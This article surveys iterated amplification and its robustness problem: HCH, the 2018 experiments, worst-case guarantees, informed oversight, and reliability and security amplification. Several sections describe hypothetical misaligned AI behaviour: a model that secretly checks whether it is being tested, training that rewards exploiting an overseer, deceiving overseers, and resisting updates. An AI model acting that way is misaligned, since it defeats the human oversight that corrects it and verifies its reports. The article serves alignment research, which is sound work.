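# Can AI agents trained by iterated amplification be guaranteed robust? Adversarial training, interpretability and verification

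## Iterated amplification and the robustness it needs

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no human could do, or check, unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in essays from 2016 onwards, and in 2018 he and colleagues at OpenAI published the first experiments. A person works on a problem with the help of several copies of the current model. The group answers better than one copy would, and a new model learns to give the group's answers quickly on its own. Copies of the new model then help the person in the next round.

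Iterated amplification is attractive for safety because the person and the copies together should always know more than the model they are training, so they can judge its work. But every round ends with an ordinary trained neural network. Its makers can learn from good test results how it behaves on typical inputs, but not what it does on the rare input where a bad action would be irreversible. A scheme for building very capable agents must avoid even one such action.

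### The missing training signal

All machine learning needs a training signal, some measure of how well the model did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal comes from. A program can compute who won a game of Go, and a human can demonstrate or judge image labelling and driving. No such program exists for designing a city's transit system, and no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge an attempt. Waiting to see how the city fares would yield about one data point per decade.

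The usual fallback is a proxy, but proxies become unreliable when a system optimises hard for them. Users' reported satisfaction, for instance, tracks real benefit fairly well until the system finds that manipulating users raises ratings more than helping them does. Imitating a human expert avoids much of this risk but limits the system to roughly the expert's level. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest-written summary of Christiano's scheme, starts from the problem of how to build a system that is both safe and far more capable than people if narrow imitation is the only safe method.

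### One round of the loop

Call the current model A(k) and the human H. H receives a question that is too hard to answer in one go and names a subquestion. A copy of A(k) answers it. H reads the answer, names another subquestion, and after a few of these combines the replies into an answer to the original question. This is *amplification*: many copies of a model, at first with a human, divide a task and combine the answers, which makes a more capable but slower system. That system is the *overseer*. Then comes *distillation*, in which one fast model trains to reproduce the overseer's answers, or to win its approval. In symbols,

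A(k+1) = Distill(Amplify(A(k))),

with the human sitting inside Amplify.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. If they keep splitting, they eventually reach questions like "is this line in the log file suspicious?", which a person can answer directly. The method assumes that people can identify the parts of a task that is too big for them to do, and that they can do the smallest parts themselves.

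The model starts out random and its answers are useless, so H ignores them and answers only the questions that are easy enough to answer alone. Once the model has learned those answers, it can give H slightly useful help, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. The help doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the overseer can still teach the model something.

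A reader's comment on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* shows how fast the imitated group could grow. In the comment's example, the first model is a rock, and each overseer is one human with two copies of the latest model. A(1) then imitates one human, A(2) imitates three, and A(k) imitates 2ᵏ − 1. After thirty rounds, the model would imitate about a billion people, if no round lost anything.

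The same commenter thinks the loop is safe when the new model imitates the overseer and unsafe when it optimises a reward the overseer gives. The worry is presumably that a model searching for high-scoring outputs will also find some that score well because the overseer made a mistake. Christiano nevertheless prefers training for approval, so the worry applies to the version he favours.

Iterated amplification is usually compared to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned to predict the results of its own look-ahead search. In Go, the rules determine who has won, but in iterated amplification the goal is defined only by how the human splits questions and combines the answers.

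The tree of questions and subquestions serves to train the model, but Christiano and colleagues expect the distilled model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps by shortcuts that bear no resemblance to the human's method. This is good for capability, since dividing a problem into independent parts is often a clumsy way to solve it. But a person may trust the tree because each small step looks sensible, and that trust does not automatically extend to the network that replaces it.

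### HCH, the ideal limit

If distillation were perfect and the loop ran forever, it would approach what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. Nobody can build this, so a real system has to use a learned prediction of Hugh in each position. The resulting system can be no more capable than the predictor, and Christiano says he doesn't know whether it would be as capable.

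HCH helps separate two worries. The first is that an endless tree of careful people might not give acceptable answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doubts that it would. He argues that if the tree is far cleverer than the people in it, the cleverness comes from how they interact, and an interaction that powerful might also produce behaviour none of them would endorse. The second worry is that the trained network might not be a safe approximation of the tree. Robustness concerns the network, so it would remain a problem even if Yudkowsky were wrong about the tree.

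### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. One of them takes a permutation of 64 items (a fixed shuffle) and asks where an item ends up after many applications of it. The decomposition is simple. To apply the shuffle forty times, apply it twenty times, then apply it twenty times more to the result; twenty splits into ten and ten in the same way. The model could look up what a single application does, but nobody gave it correct answers to the hard questions. The other problems were

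- finding the distance between two points in a directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges,
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point,
- working out a variable's value from a chain of 64 assignments,
- summing a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern.

Training began with problems of size 8, and the size increased one step towards 64 each time the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

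The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification saved expert effort. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the "human", depending on the task.

The quotation marks are there because a hand-written algorithm played the human's role. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world problems. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about robustness, which they weren't designed to study. The researchers measured average accuracy on held-out questions and didn't search for the unusual inputs on which the trained model performs worst. Errors were also harmless, since the tasks were problems like finding a shortest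 path.

### Present-day relatives

Google DeepMind uses the name *amplified oversight* for methods derived from or related to iterated amplification. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define the goal as feedback on a single output that is as good as a human would give if they understood every reason behind the output and had unlimited time to reflect. Suppose a model drafts a contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but if a second model points out a possible flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether it is one.

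Several methods fit the description. In critique, a model lists faults in an output for a human rater; people with this help caught more bugs in model-written code than people without it. In debate, two copies of a model attack each other's answers before a human judge. Recursive reward modelling, the method most similar to iterated amplification, trains models on easier tasks and uses them to help people judge harder ones. Shah and colleagues plan to put most of their effort into debate, mainly because of its theoretical properties. The experiments they review had mixed results. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not do significantly better than asking the judge directly, and one attempt to train debaters against each other improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

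*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a method more distantly related to amplification. It combines weak models token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and uses the result to supervise a stronger model. The paper reports significant gains on both familiar data and data unlike the training data. Both approaches rest on the hope that several weak systems together can teach a strong one, but this method has no person splitting up the task, which is what defines the goal in amplification.

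The entry on iterated amplification in Shah and colleagues' survey of oversight methods cites the 2018 proposal but names no deployed agent produced by the full loop. Shah and colleagues call their whole approach a research agenda. Their account leaves open whether a company has trained an agent this way without announcing it.

Their plan does draw a distinction directly relevant to Christiano's scheme. They trace misalignment to two sources: a flawed reward, and a system that ends up pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike those it trained on. They use amplified oversight to address the flawed reward, and propose separate work, called robust training, for unfamiliar situations. So although they are investing heavily in better overseers, they do not expect a better overseer alone to produce a safe model.

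### Averages and worst cases

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says that distillation must "robustly" preserve alignment. Comparing two kinds of guarantee shows how demanding this requirement is.

An *average-case guarantee* bounds a model's mean loss over a stated distribution D of inputs, so that E[L(x)] ≤ ε, where L(x) is the loss on an input x drawn from D. A *worst-case guarantee* means that no input in a stated set S produces a *catastrophe*, an action that a competent overseer would judge unacceptable even once. An average-case guarantee allows a loss of 1 on a fraction ε of inputs if the loss is zero on the rest, and it doesn't cover inputs that D never produces.

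Now some numbers. Suppose a model acts catastrophically in one decision per million, which for most purposes would be a superb error rate. Over ten million independent decisions the expected number of catastrophes is

10⁷ × 10⁻⁶ = 10,

and the probability of none at all is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005%.

For a 99% chance of getting through the same ten million decisions without a catastrophe, the rate would have to drop to about one in a billion. This assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. If they cluster because many copies of the model meet the same odd situation at once, a clean record becomes more likely. But at a rate of one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes is still ten, and they would happen together.

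### Which failures have to be impossible

Christiano doesn't promise that a model will never err, since nobody can. He distinguishes *benign failures*, in which the system performs badly, from *malign failures*, in which it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. A benign failure can still be serious if the system is in charge of something dangerous or an attacker exploits its confusion. But only in a malign failure does the system systematically work against what people want, using all of its ability. Christiano thinks that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is probably neither possible nor necessary, and he hopes to eliminate malign ones instead. Commenting on a summary of his agenda, he said that the scheme is meant to avoid intentional catastrophic actions and isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes.

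Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish mistakes from misalignment. An agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. A system is misaligned if it confidently gives its overseers an answer it knows is false. The researchers leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering: testing, staged deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. This makes the task smaller, but a system with a perfect guarantee against malign failure could still cause a disaster through ignorance.

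Incompetence is sometimes hard to distinguish from adversarial behavior. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is only incompetence, but the search will find whichever strategy exploits that error most, so the outcome looks like the work of an opponent.

Christiano's remedy is to aim for *corrigibility*, which is easier to get right than a person's full preferences. An agent can be wrong about which shade of blue its user wants on the wall and still know that the user would object to being locked out of the house. A corrigible agent is disposed to keep its users informed, in control and able to correct it. Earlier writers often used "corrigible" for narrow behaviour like respecting an off switch, but Christiano means a broader attitude that includes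 helping people find out whether they built the right system. Corrigibility also differs from serving someone's long-term values. An agent very skilled at serving those values might temporarily take power away from the person for their own good, and a corrigible agent would not.

He also claims that corrigibility is self-reinforcing, because a sufficiently corrigible agent helps its users find and fix its faults and so tends to become more corrigible. If that is true, training only needs to produce an agent somewhere in a broad range. Critics answer that the concept is too vague to support this claim. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a formal definition and a method for turning any goal that can be made corrigible into a corrigible version without loss of performance. The agent predicts the reward it would receive if it could block an update to itself at no cost, and that prediction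 sets its reward when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by resisting. In two gridworlds (small simulated mazes), agents learned such goals and behaved as intended. This work helps specify what the goal should be, but robustness also depends on whether a large network trained on such a goal would hold to it on every input, which remains an open question.

### Low stakes, high stakes and learning with catastrophes

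Good average behaviour is enough in situations that Christiano calls *low-stakes*, where no small number of decisions matters much and people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. When the world changes, the model does badly until its makers retrain it on the new cases, but the total damage stays small.

Christiano formalizes this. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change expected utility, k the number of decisions made before new data can affect the model, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to come within O(ρk√T) of the utility an aligned model would achieve. The average shortfall per decision is then of order ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If ρ is one unit, k is 100 and T is a hundred million, the shortfall is roughly 0.01 units per decision, leaving out the constant factor. The proof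 behind such bounds covers only convex losses, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano argues from experience that something similar should still hold.

Even in a low-stakes setting, a society could slide into deep trouble through thousands of small decisions that nobody understood. Preventing this takes a good training signal, which amplification is meant to provide. In a *high-stakes* setting, one decision can do irreversible damage, so retraining afterwards doesn't help. ρ is then as large as everything there is to lose, which makes the bound useless.

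For high stakes, Christiano poses a different problem, *learning with catastrophes*. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, it has access to an oracle, a judge who can look at any transcript, including an invented one, and say whether it is catastrophic. During deployment, there is no time to consult the oracle. A single catastrophic transcript from the real world is a complete failure. The goal is to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. The two measures of an algorithm's performance are therefore its probability of catastrophe and its reward if none occurs.

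The judge should count a transcript as a failure only if the agent's observations were plausible and its decision was terrible. For example, a self-driving car that speeds up in a residential street has failed, but arguably not if it does so only when someone feeds its cameras an impossible scene.

The framework assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every possible environment, and a commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes, there is always some conceivable environment where the bad outcome happens whatever the agent does, so the judge has to assess the agent's decision given what it could have known. The same commenter suspected that even a fairly weak corrigible agent would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, so corrigibility might suffice if the stronger guarantee proved too hard to achieve.

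A person can judge a weak system. A powerful system might take harmful actions that look harmless to any unaided human, so Christiano wants its judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent in training. Amplification is supposed to supply that team.

Given such a judge and unlimited computing power, the problem would be easy to solve. Before each real episode, a developer could run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and start again. For a competent learner, this process provably ends, and the number of corrections is at most the number needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially with their length, so no one can search them all. Christiano hopes that adversarial training, interpretability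 and formal verification might, in combination, make up for the lack of an exhaustive search.

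## Why safety in one training round does not carry over to the next

In iterated amplification, people oversee the first model, A(1), and copies of A(1) then help them oversee A(2). After enough rounds, nobody could assess the newest model without help from its predecessors. The argument for trusting that model is therefore an induction from two premises, that A(1) is safe and that A(k+1) is safe whenever A(k) is. Ordinary training doesn't justify the second premise, and it isn't obvious what would.

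### The inductive argument

Christiano wants every agent in the chain to satisfy two guarantees. The *performance guarantee* is an average-case one: the agent does well on most of the tasks it faces. The *control guarantee* is a worst-case one: the agent never behaves malignly, whatever the input. The argument then runs like this:

1. A(k) satisfies both guarantees.
2. Amplify(A(k)) consists of copies of A(k), so it satisfies both as well, and it is more capable than A(k).
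3. Amplify(A(k)) oversees the training of A(k+1), rewarding good work and penalising malign behaviour, so A(k+1) satisfies both guarantees too.

In an online exchange with Christiano, a commenter pointed out that step 3 doesn't follow. Distillation searches a huge space of possible networks for one that scores well, and the network it finds may have a malign tendency that nobody intended. The overseer has to notice this tendency. But its control guarantee covers only its own behaviour, so a well-behaved overseer could still approve a malign network. Its performance guarantee covers only its average performance, so it could miss an obscure tendency in one particular model.

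The commenter concluded that the argument needs a third guarantee. The overseer must detect every violation of the control guarantee in any agent from a class that includes all later distilled models. It must also detect any agent in that class that lacks this ability to detect violations. The second requirement is needed because copies of A(k+1) will make up the next overseer. If A(k+1) were harmless but poor at detecting violations, the problem would not show until it had to inspect A(k+2).

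### Testing the same model again and again

The third guarantee would itself be a worst-case guarantee about a very difficult skill, and Christiano hopes to do without it. In his version, the overseer's task is roughly "find an input on which the new model behaves malignly, if there is one". He says that this literal query won't work and that finding one that does is a research goal. An overseer that is good at the task on average will find such an input with reasonably high probability, so his approach doesn't depend on the overseer's worst-case behavior.

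The commenter gave a counterexample in which the overseer finds the flaw in every model it might have to inspect except the one that training actually produces. Its average performance is excellent, but it still fails to catch the malign model.

Christiano's answer was to have the overseer try to verify the current model over and over, which he hopes will turn average-case skill into worst-case assurance. This task would make up roughly half of the overseer's work in training, so an overseer that did it badly could not perform well on average. If the overseer fails 10% of the time, then 10% of the tests fail, which is very different from a model that fails catastrophically on 10% of its inputs.

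If the tests are independent, an overseer that misses a flaw one time in ten would miss it twelve times in a row with probability 10⁻¹². But if it misses the flaw because it never thinks to look in the right place, it will miss it all twelve times. More training on the task might fix such a blind spot, but the error signal for training comes from Amplify(A) checking a random sample of the subtasks, so a blind spot that Amplify(A) shares would not show up as an error.

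Christiano's argument therefore depends on the test being "not too hard". He means roughly that a hard task breaks into subtasks, and some learnable model does well on most of them. Training then brings A up to about that model's level, so Amplify(A) succeeds at the original task. When he calls robustness a subproblem of alignment, he means the problem of setting up the test so that this holds. Part of the evidence would come from trying the easy subtasks in advance. The rest would come from an argument that if machine learning can do something impactful in the world, it can also do the checking needed to do it safely, because the checking isn't much harder.

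The commenter asked what would happen if the current model drifted into a region where no learnable model could verify it. Christiano thinks the approach fails anyway if no one can train a certifiably benign model. The commenter also objected that passing most inspections still leaves some malign models along the way. Christiano replied that once a model seems acceptable, its developers can freeze it and run the tests for much longer.

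### The dispute over regret bounds

A model in training changes constantly, and so do the tasks it faces. Christiano therefore relies on an *online* guarantee, which doesn't assume a fixed distribution of inputs. Such guarantees limit *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best model in some comparison class. A standard bound for a learner that sees only the loss of the option it chose has the form

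regret after T tasks ≤ 2√(d · log d · T),

where d is the number of options. As in Christiano's low-stakes bound, the average per task shrinks like 1/√T.

The commenter worried that d would be exponentially large, which would make the bound useless. Christiano replied that the two d's stand for different things. The d inside the logarithm is the number of models in the comparison class, which can be enormous without making the bound much worse. Even for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, the natural logarithm is only about 693. The d outside the logarithm measures how hard it is to find a good action by trial and error. Demonstrations from the overseer should make it much smaller, because a learner that has been shown a good action doesn't have to try everything at random.

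If the model's regret so far is 1,000 units below the provable bound and each error adds one unit, the model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. So even if someone repeats a test a few times, the bound doesn't show that at least one of the answers is probably right.

Christiano agreed that this could happen. He said you would need to run the test 1,001 times to guarantee one good answer, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of all training. He wants the bound only to guarantee a minimum average performance over the whole sequence.

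That is a reasonable answer while the model is still in the laboratory and developers can easily run another thousand tests, although they have to know how much of the allowance is left to know when to stop. After deployment the unused allowance is much more worrying, because the model may make its remaining errors at any time and one of them may be irreversible. Developers could in principle use up the allowance during training, but Christiano called this extremely infeasible because they would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model can make. The bound would also be unnecessary if they could find every mistake.

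The commenter added that human feedback might be very slow compared with the speed at which deployed AI systems think. Developers would then have to wait for the feedback or proceed without enough of it. Christiano agreed that this is a problem and noted that it affects any machine-learning system. He thought it more likely than not that, if iterated amplification works at all, the human's role can be reduced to answering very small queries or eliminated. The lower-level agents might then stay reliable on any distribution.

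Researchers are still studying the gap between training loss and behaviour outside training, for instance in *Learning Theory*, an agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the core difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes".

Another commenter doubted that the two guarantees would be enough even if they held in every round. Together they amount to scoring a policy π by

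V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)),

where f is the average performance of actions a on observations o, and c measures how catastrophic the policy is on its worst observation. But what people want from a policy often isn't a sum over separate decisions. One wrong character matters a lot in a program that is otherwise correct, and not at all in a program that already fails to run. Christiano replied that the catastrophe term was never meant to fix this, and that the overseer can take such effects into account when it assigns rewards. He is trying to rule out one class of failures, which is less than finding the best policy.

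### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer can be much more capable than a model and still not know what makes one of the model's actions dangerous. Yudkowsky calls a closely related difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. A developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it. It's much harder to verify that the program does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. Training can reward X directly, but no simple test can rule out every hidden side effect.

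Christiano's plan has two parts. The first, *informed oversight*, gives the overseer enough insight into the model's thinking to tell when an action it is judging has an undesirable hidden effect. One way to do this might be to let the model share weights with a second network that explains its decisions. The second part covers actions the model hasn't taken yet: the developers would use the overseer, with the same kind of insight, to look for situations in which the model is especially likely to behave badly, or for proofs that it won't.

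*Ascription universality* is Christiano's name for a strong version of what informed oversight needs. An overseer is universal with respect to a model if, under any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the model's computation, someone who had already heard the overseer's view would learn nothing more from those beliefs. One such belief might be that a certain phrase will make raters approve a bad answer. The definition includes beliefs the model never states, so a model could not gain an advantage over its overseer by withholding information.

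In the induction, this would provide much of what the commenter's third guarantee requires, since an overseer that knows everything the model knows should also know when the model is trying to deceive it. But a model may be disposed to respond malignly to a situation it has never met, and in that case there may be no current belief for the overseer to uncover.

It is unclear whether informed oversight is achievable. A different commenter described an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on corrigible behaviour and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it's still in a test. An overseer that reads only the agent's justifications may never see that 1%. Christiano answered that the overseer can also probe the agent in hypothetical situations, and may be able to use the agent's internal state without reading it explicitly. Yudkowsky thinks this is too much to expect. He argues that if someone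 could inspect small steps of thought for properties that add up to intelligence and alignment, they could use the same knowledge to build an aligned system directly. Christiano disagrees, because one might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective.

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, lists obstacles that might make it fail. One is that informed oversight could be impossible even if amplification works quite well, most likely where the overseer has to decide what counts as catastrophic.

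### When the model exploits its overseer

Training can also push a model towards outputs that its overseer misjudges. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, examines this risk in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). FAR.AI distinguishes the *main system*, which will act in the world, from *helper* systems, which train or check it, and rates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit a helper. It describes these ratings as subjective.

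| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Debate, recursive reward modelling | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

If the overseer's score is the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the overseer. The system doesn't need to plan this, because gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights, reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score. An overseer that keeps learning during training can correct itself after an error if people spot the exploit in time. But the main system may find exploits faster than people can respond, or it may fool the people too.

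Imitative amplification does better because the model learns to copy the overseer's answers and gains nothing by fooling the overseer. Each copy in the question tree also has an incentive to avoid asking questions likely to make the others fail. But the copies have information about their own weaknesses, so FAR.AI rates their ability to exploit one another as high. One adversarial answer could then "infect" the rest of the tree. The low incentive to exploit applies only to imitation, so Christiano's preferred version, which trains for approval, belongs closer to the high-risk rows of the table.

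FAR.AI suggests arranging the training so that an overseer can recover from a few mistakes. For instance, developers could periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the current overseer. The overseer could then fail against a new attack, as long as it didn't keep failing against the same one. If the retrained system were very different from the original, that would suggest the original had been exploiting something.

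This would help within a round. But if an exploit survives to the end of the round, the developers build the next overseer from the model that uses it, and they lose the trustworthy judge that might have caught it.

### Yudkowsky on imperfect copies

Yudkowsky very much likes the idea of exactly imitating a trustworthy person, because the imitation would be just as trustworthy as the person and so would avoid the X-and-only-X problem. But he objects that nobody will get an exact imitation, and that the guarantee of trustworthiness may disappear quickly as the copy becomes less exact.

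How quickly safety is lost between rounds depends on the kind of error in the copy. A copy that is just like Christiano but five IQ points duller would probably be safe. If the copy's outputs only have to be close to his by some numerical measure, a clever adversary could find harmful outputs within the permitted distance. If we know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, we have no protection against harms people can't detect. Iterated amplification compounds the difficulty because later models imperfectly imitate groups of models that are already imperfect imitations.

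Yudkowsky also thinks that copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. It's easier to build a program that beats a historical Go master than one whose moves a scholar would mistake for the master's. A system able to imitate a person in every respect would therefore have to be very powerful, and its developers would need a way to trust it before amplification began.

Christiano agrees that he can't rely on perfect imitation and says he doesn't. He expects the copies to "mess up all over the place". He aims to ensure that they never optimise in ways that work against their users, so that a copy can be much less competent than the original and still be safe. For this he relies on informed oversight and worst-case training, and he told Yudkowsky that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either proved impossible.

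A model that only has to avoid malign behaviour doesn't have to match the overseer in every detail, if it can leave a wide margin around anything irreversible. Christiano hopes that leaving this margin isn't much harder than doing the task without one, and that developers can train for it. One commenter thought the margin was an illusion for very large tasks. If an AI system is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning, and its small decisions may go wrong together.

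An earlier proposal for handling bad copies was to train a million varied predictors, find cases where they disagreed, check those cases against a real human, and discard the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that this meant a millionfold loss of efficiency. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable and said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail. He has since become pessimistic about large ensembles, even ones that a single network represents implicitly, but he has kept the idea of having several copies correct one another on a much smaller scale.

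### Reliability amplification

Amplification multiplies errors. Suppose that an overseer consults ten copies of a model and one bad answer is enough to spoil the result. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the group fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If the next model imitates the group faithfully, it fails about as often as the group, and amplifying it multiplies the failure rate again. Even a failure rate that starts at one in a million would reach about 63% after six rounds.

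Christiano calls the reverse process *reliability amplification*. It combines several agents that usually behave well into a group that does so more reliably. He models a slightly unreliable agent as a random draw that gives a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. In his scheme, three independently drawn agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

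If all three agents are benign, so is the result. At least two are malign with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε².

The difficult case is one malign agent among three, which happens with probability about 3ε. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would choose the malign one a third of the time, giving an overall failure rate of about ε, the same as for a single agent. So the scheme helps only if the benign agents can recognise each other's proposals as better. If they always can, only groups with a malign majority fail.

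Take ε = 10⁻⁶ and assume perfect recognition. A majority of three then fails about 3 × 10⁻¹² of the time. Over 10⁹ decisions, the expected number of failures falls from

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000

to

10⁹ × 3 × 10⁻¹² = 0.003.

Now suppose that some situation also makes every copy behave malignly, and that the group meets it once in 10⁸ decisions. All three copies will vote for the malign action each time, so the expected number of failures is now about ten. Using five copies, or five hundred, would not reduce that number. Bringing this source of failure down to 0.003 as well would require the group to meet the situation only once in about 3 × 10¹¹ decisions.

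For neural networks, a shared trigger is more realistic than independent failure. Christiano illustrates independent failure with a human example, in which he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million. Three copies of him plausibly wouldn't feel it on the same day. But three copies of a trained network have identical weights, so their answers to the same input differ only through the randomness added during generation. A reader of Christiano's proposal asked where a failure that doesn't depend on the input would come from, and expected most failures to be responses to particular inputs.

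Voting has other requirements, even when failures are independent:

- **The copies have to agree on an answer.** Suppose that there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If copies with different good answers can't come to an agreement, there may be no way to identify the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1%.
- **They have to share their plans.** When a task takes many steps, choosing one agent's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands. If the agent then fails, the others can't take over. They need to work out a common plan that any of them could continue.
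- **Their abilities have to be balanced.** A malign superintelligence in a group with two well-meaning humans would probably get its way, or at least push the group towards mistakes too subtle for the humans to see.

Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the problem, so the group gains reliability at the expense of capability. Amplification does the opposite. Suppose that reliability amplification improves reliability by a factor R and costs Δ units of capability, while ordinary amplification adds Δ′ units and worsens reliability by a factor R′. The two together make progress if

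Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose the vote makes the group 1,000 times more reliable but lowers its capability by three units, and each step of amplification adds two units of capability but makes failures ten times as common. After three steps of amplification, the group is as reliable as it was at the start and has gained a net three units of capability. Christiano thinks it quite plausible, but not certain, that some real procedure meets the condition. He thinks that if reliability amplification works badly, cascading failures could doom any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

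Training for approval gives some protection against random errors by the overseer. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the expected reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) shifts by at most 0.01, and a learner should still avoid actions that the overseer strongly dislikes. Imitation is more sensitive to these errors, since a perfect imitator would reproduce them at the same rate. But training for approval is more exposed than imitation to systematic errors that a model can exploit.

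A more recent proposal applies the same principle to different models instead of copies of one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk, describes a method for combining several generative models that keeps its safety guarantees when an adversary controls fewer than half of them. The guarantees depend on how much the good models overlap in the outputs to which they assign high probability, and the speaker says he has no answer for where the good models come from. In iterated amplification, each model is trained from the previous one, so it's hard to see why a majority would be good if the model they came from was not.

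### Security amplification

Voting doesn't help with shared triggers, so Christiano separately proposes *security amplification*, which aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He calls an input an *attack* if it makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. An attack might be a clever argument that persuades any copy of a person to sabotage the project.

The group is meant to keep its members from ever seeing a complicated input. It breaks each query into simpler ones, repeatedly, until it reaches a set of foundational queries of complexity k₀. If the simplest attack on an individual has complexity kᴬ, and kᴬ is greater than k₀, then a carefully divided query reaches each member only in pieces too simple to contain an attack. A successful attack on the group would have to be more complex than kᴬ. Building groups out of groups should raise this threshold further,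 until no feasible input is complex enough to succeed.

For this Christiano needs a measure of complexity. He imagines a person who picks queries at random by any method that isn't actively evil. Let µ(Q) be the probability that the person picks the query Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so a query that turns up once in 2²⁰ attempts has a complexity of 20 bits. Half of the time, the person uses one special method: pick a random query, then pick one of the subqueries that would arise in answering it.

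That method makes subqueries relatively probable, and therefore simple. Suppose that each query has N subqueries, and that the subquery Q′ could have come from any of the parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where the 2 is there because the person uses the special method only half of the time. Q′ is simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. With N = 16 that is 1/32, and since 32 = 2⁵, the subquery must discard about five bits of information about where it came from. "When did this happen?" is a good subquery in this respect. It could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu, and nobody who saw only the subquery could tell which.

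Discarding five bits only keeps the subquery as complex as the original query, so the split has to discard six to make it one bit simpler. Christiano thinks the true requirement is less strict, because people also have other ways of arriving at simple queries. He also says this definition of complexity can't be right and that he expects a better one.

Christiano suggests testing directly whether simple queries are safe. A person who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, which makes it feasible to check the equivalent of 10⁸ random queries. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and quite unsafe assuming the same of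 10³⁰. He doesn't know where in between attacks begin to appear.

That uncertain range runs from about 27 to about 100 bits. If each split made queries one bit simpler, getting from the top of the range to the bottom would take about 73 layers of splitting. Finding no attack in 10⁸ random queries is also limited evidence of safety. The true rate could still be as high as one in 33 million at the 95% confidence level, and a large tree of questions can easily make more than 33 million calls. The most serious limitation is that the test measures attacks on a human, but after distillation a network takes the human's place. A query that is harmless to a person might still harm the network.

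Some human skills can't be broken down into smaller tasks without loss. A person who learned French from examples may be able to translate a sentence only by reading the whole of it. Christiano proposes to break such tasks down and accept the loss. After enough splitting, the group might know no French at all and have to look up each word in a dictionary. In effect, a more limited overseer, who can answer only the billion most common queries, has replaced the original one. The proposal then depends on whether enough copies of that overseer could still work their way up to any level of ability, perhaps by learning how to use expertise in the outside world.

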